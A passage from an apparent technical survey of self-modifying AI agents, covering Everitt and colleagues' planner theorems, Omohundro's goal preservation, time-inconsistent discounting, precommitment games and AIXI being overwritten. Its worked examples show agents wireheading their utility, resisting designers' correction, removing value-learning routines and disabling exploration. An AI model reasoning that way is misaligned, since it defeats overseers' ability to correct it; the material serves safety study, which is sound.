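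This argument does not show which successors an agent would choose or whether they would be any good. An agent that installs a disastrous program has a fixed counterpart that behaves just as disastrously. An agent that follows a fixed rule can also still be unpredictable to people who watch it. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to an untried number.

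## How a fixed agent plans over its own future policies

Even an agent that ruins itself has a fixed counterpart, so we cannot infer from the equivalence how well an agent will modify itself. That depends on how the agent evaluates an action that selects a successor. The agent can score the future with the utility function it has now, or with the one it will have by then. It can also calculate as if its present policy will choose all its later actions, or account for the successor choosing them.

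### Three ways to value a successor

Everitt and colleagues compare three planners that differ on these two points. Let $h$ be the history so far, and let $a$ be an action that combines a world action $\check a$ with a modification. Write $u$ for the present utility function, $u'$ for the one in force after $a$, and $\pi'$ for the policy that will choose the next action. If the agent changes only its policy, $u'$ is the same as $u$. If it changes its utility function, $\pi'$ is an optimal policy for $u'$. Finally, $\pi$ is the policy whose value the agent is calculating. The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic values of the action are then

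$$Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u'(\check h\check a e) + \gamma V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(hae)\,\big],$$
$$Q_u^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(\check h\check a e) + \gamma V_u^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(hae)\,\big],$$
$$Q_u^{\mathrm{re}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(\check h\check a e) + \gamma V_u^{\mathrm{re},\pi'}(hae)\,\big].$$

In each case, $V$ is the value of the action that the policy in its superscript takes next. The hedonistic planner scores each step with the utility function the agent will have after acting at that step. The other two use the present utility function $u$ for every step. The ignorant planner assumes that $\pi$ will keep choosing actions, whatever successor the current action selects. The realistic planner assumes that the selected successor, $\pi'$, will choose the next action, which may select another successor, and so on.

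Take the chess agent that can replace its utility function through a bug in the text interface. Suppose honest play earns 0.6 a step on average, the agent can do no better by playing chess, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the model the agent can make an honest move and set its utility function to a constant 1 in the same action. All moves are then equally good to the successor, and we can suppose that it plays worthless ones, which earn nothing by the original function. The three planners value this action as follows:

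$$Q^{\mathrm{he}} = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10,$$
$$Q^{\mathrm{ig}} = 0.6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6,$$
$$Q^{\mathrm{re}} = 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.6.$$

The 6 in the second line is the value of playing honestly forever, $0.6/(1-0.9)$, because the ignorant planner expects its present policy to continue.

| Planner | Utility function it uses | Policy it expects to follow | Value of modifying | Value of never modifying |
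|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later one | The present one | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The successor | 0.6 | 6 |

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by applying its initial utility function $u_1$ to what happens when its successors actually choose the actions. By this measure the modified agent is worth 0.6, so only the realistic planner gets the right answer. Using this measure assumes that $u_1$ expresses what the designers want.

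### Judging the future by a later goal

Their Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic planner's answer to every environment. A policy that sets the utility function to a constant 1 at every step is optimal for this planner, whatever the policy does in the world. Utility at any step is at most 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this policy reaches that maximum from any history.

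The theorem does not rule out an equally good honest policy, but the chess agent has none. The model allows only beliefs that give every percept a positive probability, and some percepts contain a reward below 1. If the agent keeps its original utility function for even one step, it therefore expects less than 1 at that step and less than 10 overall.

Changing the hedonistic formula so that the planner correctly expects its successor to choose the later moves would not help. The constant function gives even worthless moves a utility of 1, so the modification is still worth 10. Everitt and colleagues note that the equivalent of the theorem holds for this version too.

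Reinforcement learning can easily lead to this kind of evaluation. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that a physical system has to compute the reward function, and an agent may be able to modify that system. If the agent maximises its total future reward, and the function in place at the time computes each reward, the agent has a reason to change the function. The paper recommends an agent that simulates the likely results of different policies and scores them all with its current reward function. This requires a model of the environment. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) observes that model-free agents, which learn the value of actions directly from the rewards they receive, do not meet this requirement.

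The agent's behaviour after the modification depends on details that the theorem leaves open. Everitt and colleagues worry most about an agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its constant utility, and they compare it to a computer virus, which can be very simple yet hard to stop. They also mention a milder outcome, in which the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. Which outcome occurs could depend on how the agent scores the steps after a shutdown. If they count as 0, it has a strong reason to keep running, but if the constant function gives them a utility of 1 as well, it has none.

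### Overlooking the successor

An ignorant planner has no reason to prefer or avoid the constant utility function. Theorem 15 shows that two policies have exactly the same ignorant value if they differ only in the successor they name after one particular history. The theorem assumes that utility does not depend on past modifications and that the policies involved do not consult them.

The proof compares the two policies one step at a time. Both take the same world action, so they expect the same percepts and the same utility at this step. In the formula, the policy under evaluation also makes the next choice, whatever successor it named. The same reasoning therefore applies at every later step, and the two policies have equal value. An optimal policy for an ignorant planner may therefore name any successor, including one that ruins the agent's performance.

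The most likely harm is accidental damage. An ignorant planner would count the time a Mars rover loses by driving into a rock, but it would leave out what the rover's damaged computer might do afterwards. Agents designed on the Cartesian assumption that actions never affect the agent itself are typically ignorant in this sense. An agent that predicts in detail how an action would change its program could still make the same mistake if its value function leaves the change out.

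*AGI Safety Literature Review* gives Q-learning as an example of an agent that does not predict how modifications will affect its policy. This is because, after each action, its update rule adds the value of the best action available next, even if the agent will take a different one. If an action damages the agent so that it will choose poorly afterwards, that action is still valued as if the agent would make the best choice next.

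### Why a realistic planner's successors are harmless

Under modification independence, no self-modifying agent has a higher value than the best fixed policy, so a realistic planner gains nothing by modifying itself. Theorem 20 (for changes of utility function) and Theorem 21 (for changes of policy) state that some optimal policy never modifies itself.

Other policies may be just as good, though, and some of them may modify themselves. A planner that breaks ties arbitrarily might follow one of those. Theorem 16 covers all of them. It assumes modification independence, and an initial policy $\pi_1$ that has a name and is optimal by the realistic value function. Then, for every history $h$ that the agent can reach,

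$$Q_{u_1}^{\mathrm{re}}\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q_{u_1}^{\mathrm{re}}\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big),$$

where $\pi_t$ is whichever policy is running by then. In other words, the successor's action is exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the action $\pi_1$ would have taken in its place.

The proof is by induction. The first action is optimal because $\pi_1$ chooses it. Now suppose that the policy running at step $t$ acts optimally but names a successor that would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some percept $e'$. Taking the same world action and naming $\pi_1$ instead would leave the utility at step $t$ and the probabilities of the next percept unchanged. It would lead to a better action after $e'$ and to one at least as good after any other percept. Because $e'$ has a positive probability, naming $\pi_1$ would have a strictly higher value, which contradicts the assumption that the policy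 at step $t$ acts optimally. The successor must therefore act optimally after every percept, and the same argument applies to its own successor.

Even a rare defect is enough to rule out a successor. Suppose a new chess program plays as well as the old one, except that it plays worthlessly forever if the opponent's next reply is a particular move, which has a probability of 1%. Installing it is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.99 \times 6 = 5.946$, slightly less than the 6 that the agent can get by keeping its old program, so the realistic planner doesn't install it.

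If a defect in the new program shows only after a blunder by the agent itself, and neither the old program nor the new one would ever make that blunder, the defect has no effect and the planner may install the new program. Theorem 16 allows this because it covers only the histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. The defect would matter if something outside the model forced the blunder, such as a robot arm dropping a piece on the wrong square.

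Everitt and colleagues admit that the high performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, since the realistic value function is defined to match the paper's measure of performance. Theorem 16 adds that the agents' successors continue to choose well. The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action, an idealisation that *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops.

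The theorem protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. The chess agent's utility is whatever reward the chess program reports. If the agent could rig that program to report 1 at every step, the original function would give the result a utility of 10, and a realistic planner would do it. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because the agent is changing its percepts, not itself.

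### Hibbard's proposition and the breaking of ties

One response to that problem is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives an example in which an agent earns utility by predicting a variable in its environment. If it watches the variable, it can predict correctly on three steps out of four and guess on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5, so it has a reason to keep watching. However, the agent might still rewrite its utility function into one that rewards false observations.

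Hibbard concludes in Proposition 4 that the agent will not choose to modify itself. His agent uses the realistic form of evaluation, in which the successor chooses the later actions. At each step it picks the best of all available pairs of an action and a successor. Suppose some other successor were strictly better than keeping the present policy. Then, after at least one possible observation, that successor would have to achieve more than the present policy could. But the present policy would pick the best available pair after that observation, so no successor could achieve more.

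The proposition depends on a rule for ties. If several pairs are equally good and one of them keeps the present policy, the agent keeps it. Hibbard defends the rule by asking why an agent would make the effort to modify itself for no improvement. He also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Hibbard (2015) restated the proposition in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* and added that the agent must have the resources to carry out the calculation.

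With the rule for ties, however, even an ignorant planner would never modify itself, because no modification looks better to it than staying as it is. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe Hibbard's result as showing only that *some* optimal policy is non-modifying, as do Theorems 20 and 21. Without the rule, the two planners differ. An ignorant planner may install a disastrous successor, since it sees a tie where there is none. Under Theorem 16, a realistic planner can break ties however it likes, because the tied options really are equally good by its original utility function. It may replace its program with a faster one that behaves identically, which Hibbard's rule would forbid when the two have equal value.

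### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

These results make precise a well-known informal argument about advanced AI. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, so if it can foresee this while it still cares about books, it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

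The argument depends on the realistic planner both predicting the burning and judging it by its current goal. An ignorant planner would not take the burning into account, and a hedonistic one would judge it by the arsonist's goal. Everitt and colleagues thus show that intelligence alone does not guarantee that an agent preserves its goal, since an agent could be very good at maximising either of the other two value functions.

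Theorem 16 is also weaker than goal preservation, because it ensures that the agent's actions remain optimal by the original utility function but allows the agent to replace that function. The agent could halve every utility, for example, and the same policies would remain optimal. It could even adopt a function that rewards only the moves its present policy prescribes, in which case it would play chess the same way but no longer value winning.

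Omohundro allowed for three exceptions, and each violates an assumption of the formal model. The first is a utility function that refers to itself. For example, if an agent wants its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible, its best move is to overwrite that function. Everitt and colleagues exclude this case by assuming utility doesn't depend on modifications. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists the same condition, that the reward function must not endorse modifications, and warns that it may fail when an agent learns its reward function.

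The second exception arises when the utility function takes up so much memory that it is worth deleting parts the agent never expects to use. The formal model has no penalty for using memory. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, arises in conflicts. An agent might make itself value retaliation even when retaliating harms it, and reveal this to an opponent, who would then be less likely to attack. The modification changes what the opponent does, and so changes the agent's percepts even if its own world actions stay the same. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore treats other agents' ability to observe at least part of the utility function as a necessary condition for such a change.

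*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds commercial and legal examples. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a criminal system might agree to law-abiding goals to avoid being locked up. In all these bargains the agent still judges the change by its present utility function, but it does not follow that the agent will keep that function.

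### Correction, value learning and exploration

A realistic planner is only as good as its initial utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, they will want to change it, but Everitt and colleagues expect the planner to resist. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose owners want it to play checkers as well. The robot would resist the change because it would then play less chess.

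We can estimate how strongly the agent would resist the change, using the same numbers as before. If the change takes effect after the next step and halves the time spent on chess, accepting it is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.3$. If the agent can prevent the change only by earning no reward for the next five steps, preventing it is worth $0.9^5 \times 6 \approx 3.54$, so the agent would prevent it. If prevention takes six steps, its value falls to about 3.19, and the agent would accept the change. This example goes beyond what Theorem 16 proves, because in the model only the agent can change its program. But the incentive comes directly from the realistic value function.

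*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar case in a small world of rocks and diamonds. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, but takes into account that a later function might direct its actions, avoids the user and the stored parameters of its reward function so that it can keep gathering rocks. The paper contrasts such agents with ones that ignore these changes when planning. Those agents would give up nothing to prevent a correction, for the same reason that the ignorant planner is careless about damaging itself. Making an agent foresee its successors therefore stops it from being careless about such damage, but also gives it a reason to resist correction.

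Value learning, in which an agent is meant to learn what its goals should be, has the same problem. Suppose the chess agent has a learning routine that will, with probability one half, replace its utility function with one that rewards only checkers. Under the present function, keeping the routine is also worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.3$, while installing a successor without it is worth 6, so a realistic planner removes the routine. Armstrong (2015) argues in *Motivated Value Selection* that most values would lead an agent to prevent further updates to them. He thinks the problem is worse when the agent has to learn while it works, because its current values then have many opportunities to influence the learning.

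A different design avoids part of the problem. Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions, with probabilities that depend on the history. As Hibbard points out, the average of these functions, weighted by their probabilities, is itself a single utility function that never changes:

$$u^{*}(h) = \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\,u(h).$$

Suppose the pool contains one function for chess and one for checkers, initially with equal probability, and a signal after the first step will reveal which is right. Playing the right game earns 0.6 a step, and playing the wrong one earns nothing. An agent that follows the signal expects $0.3 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.7$. If it instead installs a successor that always plays chess, it expects only $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3$. Under the fixed function $u^{*}$, the agent therefore does better by keeping its ability to learn. It might still try to influence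 the signal. If checkers were easier and earned 0.9 a step, the agent would gain by making the signal favour checkers, unless the probabilities took the interference into account.

An agent can also lose the ability to learn without having a reason to. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses a conflict, identified by Wang and colleagues, between raising expected performance and remaining able to learn. Each edit may change the range of hypotheses the agent can represent. If edits that help performance keep enlarging this range, limited corrective feedback may no longer be enough for the agent to generalise correctly.

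The third caveat from Everitt and colleagues concerns exploration. An optimal agent explores when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up, as in the lever example, where it pulls the less promising lever first. But if its initial beliefs are wrong, it can fail to explore when it should. If the agent in that example had given "sound" a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.4, pulling lever B first would have had an expected value of $0.2 \times 1.9 + 0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.74$, compared with 0.95 for lever A. It would have pulled A twice and never found out whether B lit the lamp every time.

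Designers can guard against this by making the agent take a random action now and then. Another method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that were the true one. But both methods usually lower expected utility as the agent estimates it. Suppose the chess agent makes a random move 5% of the time and earns nothing on those steps. Keeping this policy is worth 5.7, while naming a successor that never explores is worth $0.57 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.97$. A realistic planner would therefore switch exploration off. Hibbard notes that an agent can't evaluate a more accurate prediction model by looking ahead with its existing one, and has to learn the better model from past interactions. An agent that has stopped exploring may never have the interactions that would correct its model.

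## When it pays to bind one's future choices

A realistic planner gains nothing by modifying itself as long as it weighs future rewards consistently over time and nobody else responds to its program. Everitt and colleagues build both conditions into their model. An agent that weighs rewards inconsistently may do well to settle tomorrow's decision today, because it expects to want something different tomorrow. If others do respond to its program, an agent may also benefit from adopting one that they will reward it for running. Both reasons for self-modification can apply even when computing power is unlimited.

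### Preferences that change with time

Suppose an agent counts a reward in full if it arrives at the present step and at half its size if it arrives at any later step. At step 2 it can take a reward of 6, or it can wait and receive 10 at step 3. It values these options differently at different times:

| When the agent compares them | Take 6 at step 2 | Wait for 10 at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 | 5 |
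| Step 2 | 6 | 5 |

An agent that chooses the best action afresh at every step takes the 6. If it can change its program at step 1, it can install one that waits and gets 10. At step 1 it values the 6 at 3 and the 10 at 5, so it would give up a reward of up to 2 at that step to make the change.

The agent that installs the waiting program has a fixed counterpart, the policy that waits at step 2. The proof of equivalence does not depend on the agent's preferences, so it holds even when they change, and the counterpart also gets 10. But the counterpart does not maximise its current value at step 2, because it waits, which is worth 5, when taking the reward is worth 6. An agent can therefore sometimes do better than it would by choosing the action it values most at each step.

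The commitment works because the successor does not compare 5 with 6. If the agent instead left itself a note at step 1 recommending patience, it would still prefer the 6 when it read the note. The agent could also commit without changing its program, by paying someone to lock the 6 away. A designer could save it that expense by giving it the waiting policy from the start.

Whether the agent has gained depends on which of its valuations we use. If it had still been choosing by current value at step 2, it would have given up the waiting program. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by the utility function it starts with. Extending that standard to discounting favours the valuation at step 1.

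An agent that commits to a successor can still respond to new information, because a successor is a policy. Suppose a percept at the end of step 1 has a 30% chance of showing that the offer of 10 has lapsed. A program that waits regardless is worth $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$ at step 1. A program that waits if the offer stands and takes the 6 otherwise is worth $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 3 = 4.4$.

### Foreseeing the change

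An agent will give something up to bind itself only if it foresees that it will otherwise change its mind. At step 1, a planner that assumes its present preferences will govern its later choices expects to wait with or without the waiting program. It values the future at 5 either way, so it won't give up anything to install the program. At step 2, it takes the 6 instead of waiting.

The economist Robert Strotz described two ways that people who do foresee such a change can respond. They can precommit, as in the example, or they can plan consistently, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out. Consistent planning doesn't help the agent above, because taking the 6 is the only plan it would carry out. In other cases, consistent planning changes the agent's first action.

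A reader of Heinisch's post on utility functions proposed a game that shows this. The agent sends A or B, then A or B again, and a program changes the payoffs between the two choices.

| Payoffs in force | A, then A | A, then B | B, then A | B, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first choice | 10 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| At the second choice | −1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that overlooks the change sends A, hoping for 10, but then sends B and gets −1 by its original payoffs. A consistent planner realises that it will send B second whatever happens, so it sends B first too and gets 1. An agent that could install "send A twice" before the change would get 10.

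Heinisch assumed that AIXI would not foresee its own future actions and would therefore be inconsistent. Another commenter on the post compared an agent that can foresee them to a set of agents playing a game, one for each possible utility function. Each agent can choose only its own move and has to anticipate how the later ones will respond.

### Which ways of discounting are consistent

Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. Its plans remain consistent in every environment if the weights at different times differ only in scale, so that

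$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d_t \quad \text{for all } t \geq k,$$

with one list of weights $d_t$ and a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each step. Multiplying all future rewards by the same positive number cannot change which plan is best. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter gave this characterisation in 2011, for agents whose discounting may change with age. They also proved that an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent still has a rational policy, in the sense of a game between its successive selves.

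The agent with the choice between 6 and 10 breaks the condition. At step 1 it gives steps 2 and 3 equal weight, but at step 2 it gives step 3 half as much weight as step 2, and no single list of weights has both ratios.

If the weight depends only on how far away the reward is, geometric discounting is the only kind that meets the condition. Let $f(n)$ be the weight of a reward $n$ steps away. The ratio between the weights of two successive steps must be the same from every earlier step, so $f(n+1)/f(n)$ must be the same number $\gamma$ for every $n$. This gives $f(n) = \gamma^n f(0)$, the discounting that Everitt and colleagues use.

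Other schemes are also consistent if the weights can depend on the date. An agent that always gives step $t$ the weight $1/t^2$ never revises a plan without new information. At step 1 it values the next step's reward at a quarter of the present one, and at step 10 at about 83%. It becomes more patient with age, but its plans already account for that. Weighting all rewards equally up to a fixed final step is also consistent.

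The version of AIXI with an unlimited lifetime that Heinisch discusses has a moving horizon. At step $k$, the agent adds up rewards only as far as some step $m_k$, and $m_k$ increases with $k$. A commenter on the post observed that this already makes AIXI inconsistent over time, because at step $k$ the agent plans as if it will look no further than $m_k$ at the next step, when it will in fact look as far as $m_{k+1}$.

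The inconsistency can make the agent lose reward. Suppose the agent can collect a prize once, worth $t/(t+1)$ at step $t$, and its horizon covers the present step and the next two. At step 1 it plans to collect at step 3, when the prize will be worth 3/4. At step 2 its horizon reaches step 4, when the prize will be worth 4/5, so it postpones collection again. It keeps postponing forever and gets nothing. A program that collected the prize at step 3 would have received 3/4.

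AIXI would still calculate no benefit from installing that program. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that AIXI assumes its future versions will choose actions that maximise expected utility. Its formula uses utility as counted at the present step, so at step 1 AIXI expects to collect 3/4 without the program. Extending the horizon doesn't help, because the prize keeps growing and a later date always looks better.

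Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* defines several variants of AIXI, some of which have preferences that are inconsistent over time. The reinforcement-learning agent gives equal weight to every reward up to $m$ steps ahead. The knowledge-seeking agent cares only about what it will know exactly $m$ steps from now, so its target date moves at every step. The goal-seeking agent halves the weight with each further step, and this geometric discounting keeps its preferences consistent. The agents that can change their own code evaluate plans as a realistic planner does, so they can take into account that they will postpone things in the future.

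### Environments that read the program

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences may still gain from changing its program if others can see that program. Orseau and Ring studied this situation in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). Their agent closely resembles AIXI but can modify its own code. The environment can read this code but not change it, so the agent's percepts can depend on the code. An infinitely fast device outside the environment runs the code, so the model leaves out limits on computing.

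Orseau and Ring varied the utility function and the horizon to compare agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge. They devised the Simpleton Gambit to examine whether such agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. Heinisch describes the gambit as offering an agent maximal utility if it agrees to become a "simpleton" that takes the same default action forever. In their summary of the paper, Ring and Orseau say that one result was a notion of mortality, in which the agent could die by changing its code so that it no longer optimised its utility function.

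In Heinisch's own analysis, the incentive is a new utility function, and an agent that judges the future by its present goal has no reason to accept it. An environment that can read the agent's program can offer ordinary reward instead, which is more tempting. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 0.6 a step by honest work, and will receive 1 a step for as long as its code is that of the simpleton. Working honestly forever is worth 6. Working honestly for one step while installing the simpleton is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.6$, so even a realistic planner accepts.

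A policy that performs the same world actions but leaves the original code in place is worth only 0.6 if the default action earns nothing by itself. The two agents take the same world actions but receive different percepts, so modification independence fails, and so does the equivalence.

The payments need not last forever. If they stop after nine steps and the simpleton earns nothing from then on, accepting is still worth slightly more than 6. With only eight payments, accepting is worth about 5.7, and the agent refuses. When the agent accepts nine payments, it gives up all its later ability to act well, which is the right choice by its own discounted measure.

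### The precommitment game

Another case involves AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$ per step. AIXItl's optimality results assume that it is separate from its environment. The precommitment game breaks this assumption by placing AIXItl in Botworld, a simulated grid world where robots carry the machines that run their programs.

The game has two cells and lasts five steps. Rob, the player's robot, starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1. Another robot, Omega, is in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. The player's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega will drop its cargo at step 3 if Rob has committed to dropping its own at the same step. Simulating Rob's whole machine would be too much work for Omega, so it inspects only the first eight of Rob's memory registers. They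 must contain a short program, laid out in a prescribed way, that plainly makes Rob drop its cargo next and then wait.

Rob wins by going through the following steps:

1. It moves to the right cell.
2. It arranges its registers in the prescribed form.
3. The short program drops the \$1 cargo, and Omega drops the \$100 cargo.
4. After the wait, a further program takes over and lifts the \$100 cargo.
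5. Rob returns to the left cell.

A small program written for the purpose can do this, but AIXItl can't, even if the game repeats indefinitely and AIXItl keeps its memory between rounds. It controls only the register that holds Rob's next command, whereas Omega's decision depends on registers that contain the program itself. More computing power wouldn't help, since AIXI itself, running inside a suitably uncomputable version of Botworld, would fail for the same reason.

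An environment that can refer to an agent's code can penalise any agent. For example, a world could reward only agents whose program contains a particular misspelt word, and failing there would not be evidence about an agent's intelligence. The same objection would apply to Omega if it singled out AIXItl, but it accepts any robot that makes the required commitment. Its demand also has a practical purpose, because a trader who cannot predict its partner in full benefits from a quick check that never accepts a false promise. Although the exact register layout is artificial, agents can have a real need for promises that others can verify.

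An environment can also respond to how an agent computes without reading its code. In a related game, Rob and Omega each get 2 if both cooperate. Rob gets 3 if it exploits a cooperating Omega, but working out how to do so takes a lot of computation. If Omega defects, each gets 1. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if Rob heats up. If Rob runs AIXItl, it searches through an enormous number of programs at every step, so it heats up and gets 1, even if it then decides to cooperate. If Rob instead runs a trivial program that always cooperates, it gets 2 because it stays cool.

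### Responding to text and responding to behaviour

Omega's inspection depends on the text of the program. Other environments depend only on what the agent does, or would do in circumstances that may never arise. Let $\check h$ be the world history, $\check a$ the world action, $\check\pi$ the policy over world actions, and $p$ the text of the current program. The probability of the next percept $e$ can then take three forms:

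| Environment | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\rho(e \mid \check h \check a)$ |
| Behaviour-dependent | $\rho(e \mid \check h \check a, \check\pi)$ |
| Text-dependent | $\rho(e \mid \check h \check a, p)$ |

The ordinary model of agents and environments leaves out behaviour-dependent cases, because its percepts depend only on actions the agent has taken. The fixed counterpart still matches the self-modifying agent in these cases. Both have the same $\check\pi$ by construction, so a predictor that responds to $\check\pi$ responds to both in the same way.

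A trader gives an agent \$100 only if she predicts that it will then give her \$1. An agent that chooses the best action at every step would keep the \$1, so she predicts this and gives it nothing. Before she makes her prediction, the agent can install a program that pays the \$1, and it ends up with \$99. The fixed counterpart, which pays after receiving the \$100, also ends up with \$99. When it pays, it could do better by keeping the \$1, just as the agent that waits for 10 could do better at step 2 by taking the 6. Here the trader's offer creates the conflict, while the agent's preferences stay the same.

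If the trader looks for a particular text instead, agents that behave identically can get different results. A fixed program can pass a single inspection if it contains that text from the start. No fixed program can pass two inspections that require different texts, but a self-modifying agent can pass both by changing its program in between.

When an agent modifies itself at random, we need to be careful about what counts as its behaviour. Suppose an agent about to play one round of rock-paper-scissors picks at random which of three programs to install: "rock", "paper" or "scissors". Its fixed counterpart plays each move with probability 1/3. An opponent who knows only these probabilities breaks even against both agents. An opponent who finds out which program is now running, either by reading its text or by learning what it will do, always beats the self-modifying agent. He still breaks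 even against the fixed counterpart, which makes its random choice only at the moment of play. Even against a predictor who responds to behaviour, the fixed counterpart is therefore guaranteed to get the same results as the self-modifying agent only if the predictor knows no more about the agent's next move than the world history reveals.

### Counting the program as an action

One way to repair the equivalence is to count the program text as part of the world action. An action in the precommitment game would then consist of a command for Rob and new contents for its registers. Omega's response would depend only on the history of these larger actions, as in an ordinary environment. A fixed policy could win by writing the prescribed program at step 2.

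AIXItl can be embedded in this way. A surrounding program shows it the state of Rob's machine and treats its output as a complete new program for Rob. The surrounding program saves a backup of AIXItl, runs the new program until it halts, and then restores AIXItl from the backup. If the language for new programs guarantees that they all halt and gives them no access to the backup, a bad output from AIXItl can waste a turn but can't erase AIXItl. For AIXItl, writing a program is like producing any other output, and it can learn from repeated play what Omega rewards.

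However, the fixed part of this arrangement, which is the surrounding program and the backup, has to be stored somewhere. Omega looks at only eight registers, but an inspector who examined the entire memory could object to the backup, and AIXItl cannot control how the surrounding program stores it. The repair therefore restores the equivalence only if the environment does not respond to the fixed part.

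Connecting AIXItl's output directly to its own code, with no backup, would be simpler, but the agent would stop being AIXItl after the first change, and the guarantees about learning would no longer apply. An agent that starts without knowing how its code works would probably also replace itself with something useless before it learned what Omega wants.

Another repair treats the program text as part of the world's state, so that the history records it and the agent can learn that it matters. This improves the agent's predictions but doesn't restore the fixed counterpart, because a counterpart that never changes its text still receives the percepts that go with the old text. It needs an action that changes the text, which is the first repair again.

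In a later framework by Orseau and Ring, an agent treats its future versions as part of the environment. Fallenstein and Soares see an advantage in this, because the agent can use the same tools to reason about a radical change to its architecture and an action that leaves its code alone, and can compare the two. The agent also has to establish that its future versions will behave well, which AIXI takes for granted.

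### When the prediction comes before the modification

Neither repair helps if the trader decides before the agent can change anything. If she reads only the agent's original text, it could later turn itself into a perfectly reliable payer and still receive nothing.

Suppose she instead works out everything the agent will do, including how it will modify itself. An agent whose original program is certain to install "pay" then gets the \$100, and so does its fixed counterpart. But a planner that treats her decision as settled will not install "pay", because doing so would cost it \$1 if she has decided to hand over the money and gain it nothing if she has decided not to. She foresees this and gives it nothing.

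This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a predictor decides what to put in a box before the player chooses. In AIXI's environments, no percept depends on later actions, so AIXI would reason like the planner that keeps its program. An agent that chose a whole policy at the outset, considering how the trader would respond to each one, would choose to pay.

The problem is easier when the trade repeats. Suppose the trader deals with the agent at every step, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent has learned that one refusal to pay ends the trade for good. Keeping the \$1 now would cost the agent \$99 at every later step, a discounted loss of $0.9 \times 99 \times 10 = 891$ dollars. The agent therefore pays without needing a commitment, because in this setting its payment affects later percepts. If the agent knows that a round is the last, paying in that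 round has no such effect, and the original difficulty returns.

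## What AIXI does when its own program can be rewritten

The trader and Omega could read an agent's program, but only the agent could change it. On a real computer, a hardware fault, a virus or an engineer can also overwrite the program. AIXI can predict some of these takeovers, even though its formula assumes that it will choose every later action. This is because the environments it considers include some in which its outputs stop having any effect.

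### Overwriting as an environment

Suppose AIXI controls a robot up to step $T$, and a program $q$ controls it from then on. Let $\mu$ be the world, which gives the probabilities of percepts for any sequence of movements by the robot. Assume that $q$ is computable and always picks an action. We can then define an environment $\nu_q$ that receives AIXI's outputs and works as follows:

1. Up to step $T$, it passes AIXI's outputs to $\mu$ and returns the percepts that $\mu$ produces.
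2. From step $T+1$, it discards AIXI's outputs. At each step $k$ it runs $q$ on the history of the robot's movements and percepts to get an action $b_k$.
3. It passes $b_k$ to $\mu$ and returns the resulting percept.

For any $n > T$, this gives

$$\nu_q(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n}) = \mu(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_1\dots a_T\, b_{T+1}\dots b_n).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the percepts when $q$ is in control, so $\nu_q$ gives the robot's percepts their correct probabilities. If $\mu$ is in AIXI's class, so is $\nu_q$, because a program can calculate each $b_k$ by running $q$ and then approximate $\mu$ from below, and no percept depends on later outputs. Whether and when $q$ takes over can depend on anything a program can work out from the history, such as whether the robot has pressed a button. The construction also works if $q$ acts at random, with an average over its possible actions.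 Wyeth and Hutter use a closely related fact, that if programs can approximate a policy and an environment from below, they can also approximate the resulting distribution over histories from below.

AIXI's formula still maximises over its outputs after step $T$, but in $\nu_q$ those outputs don't affect the percepts. The maximum is therefore the value of letting $q$ act. Like an ignorant planner, AIXI assumes that it will go on choosing, but here the assumption doesn't change the value, so AIXI values the successor as a realistic planner would.

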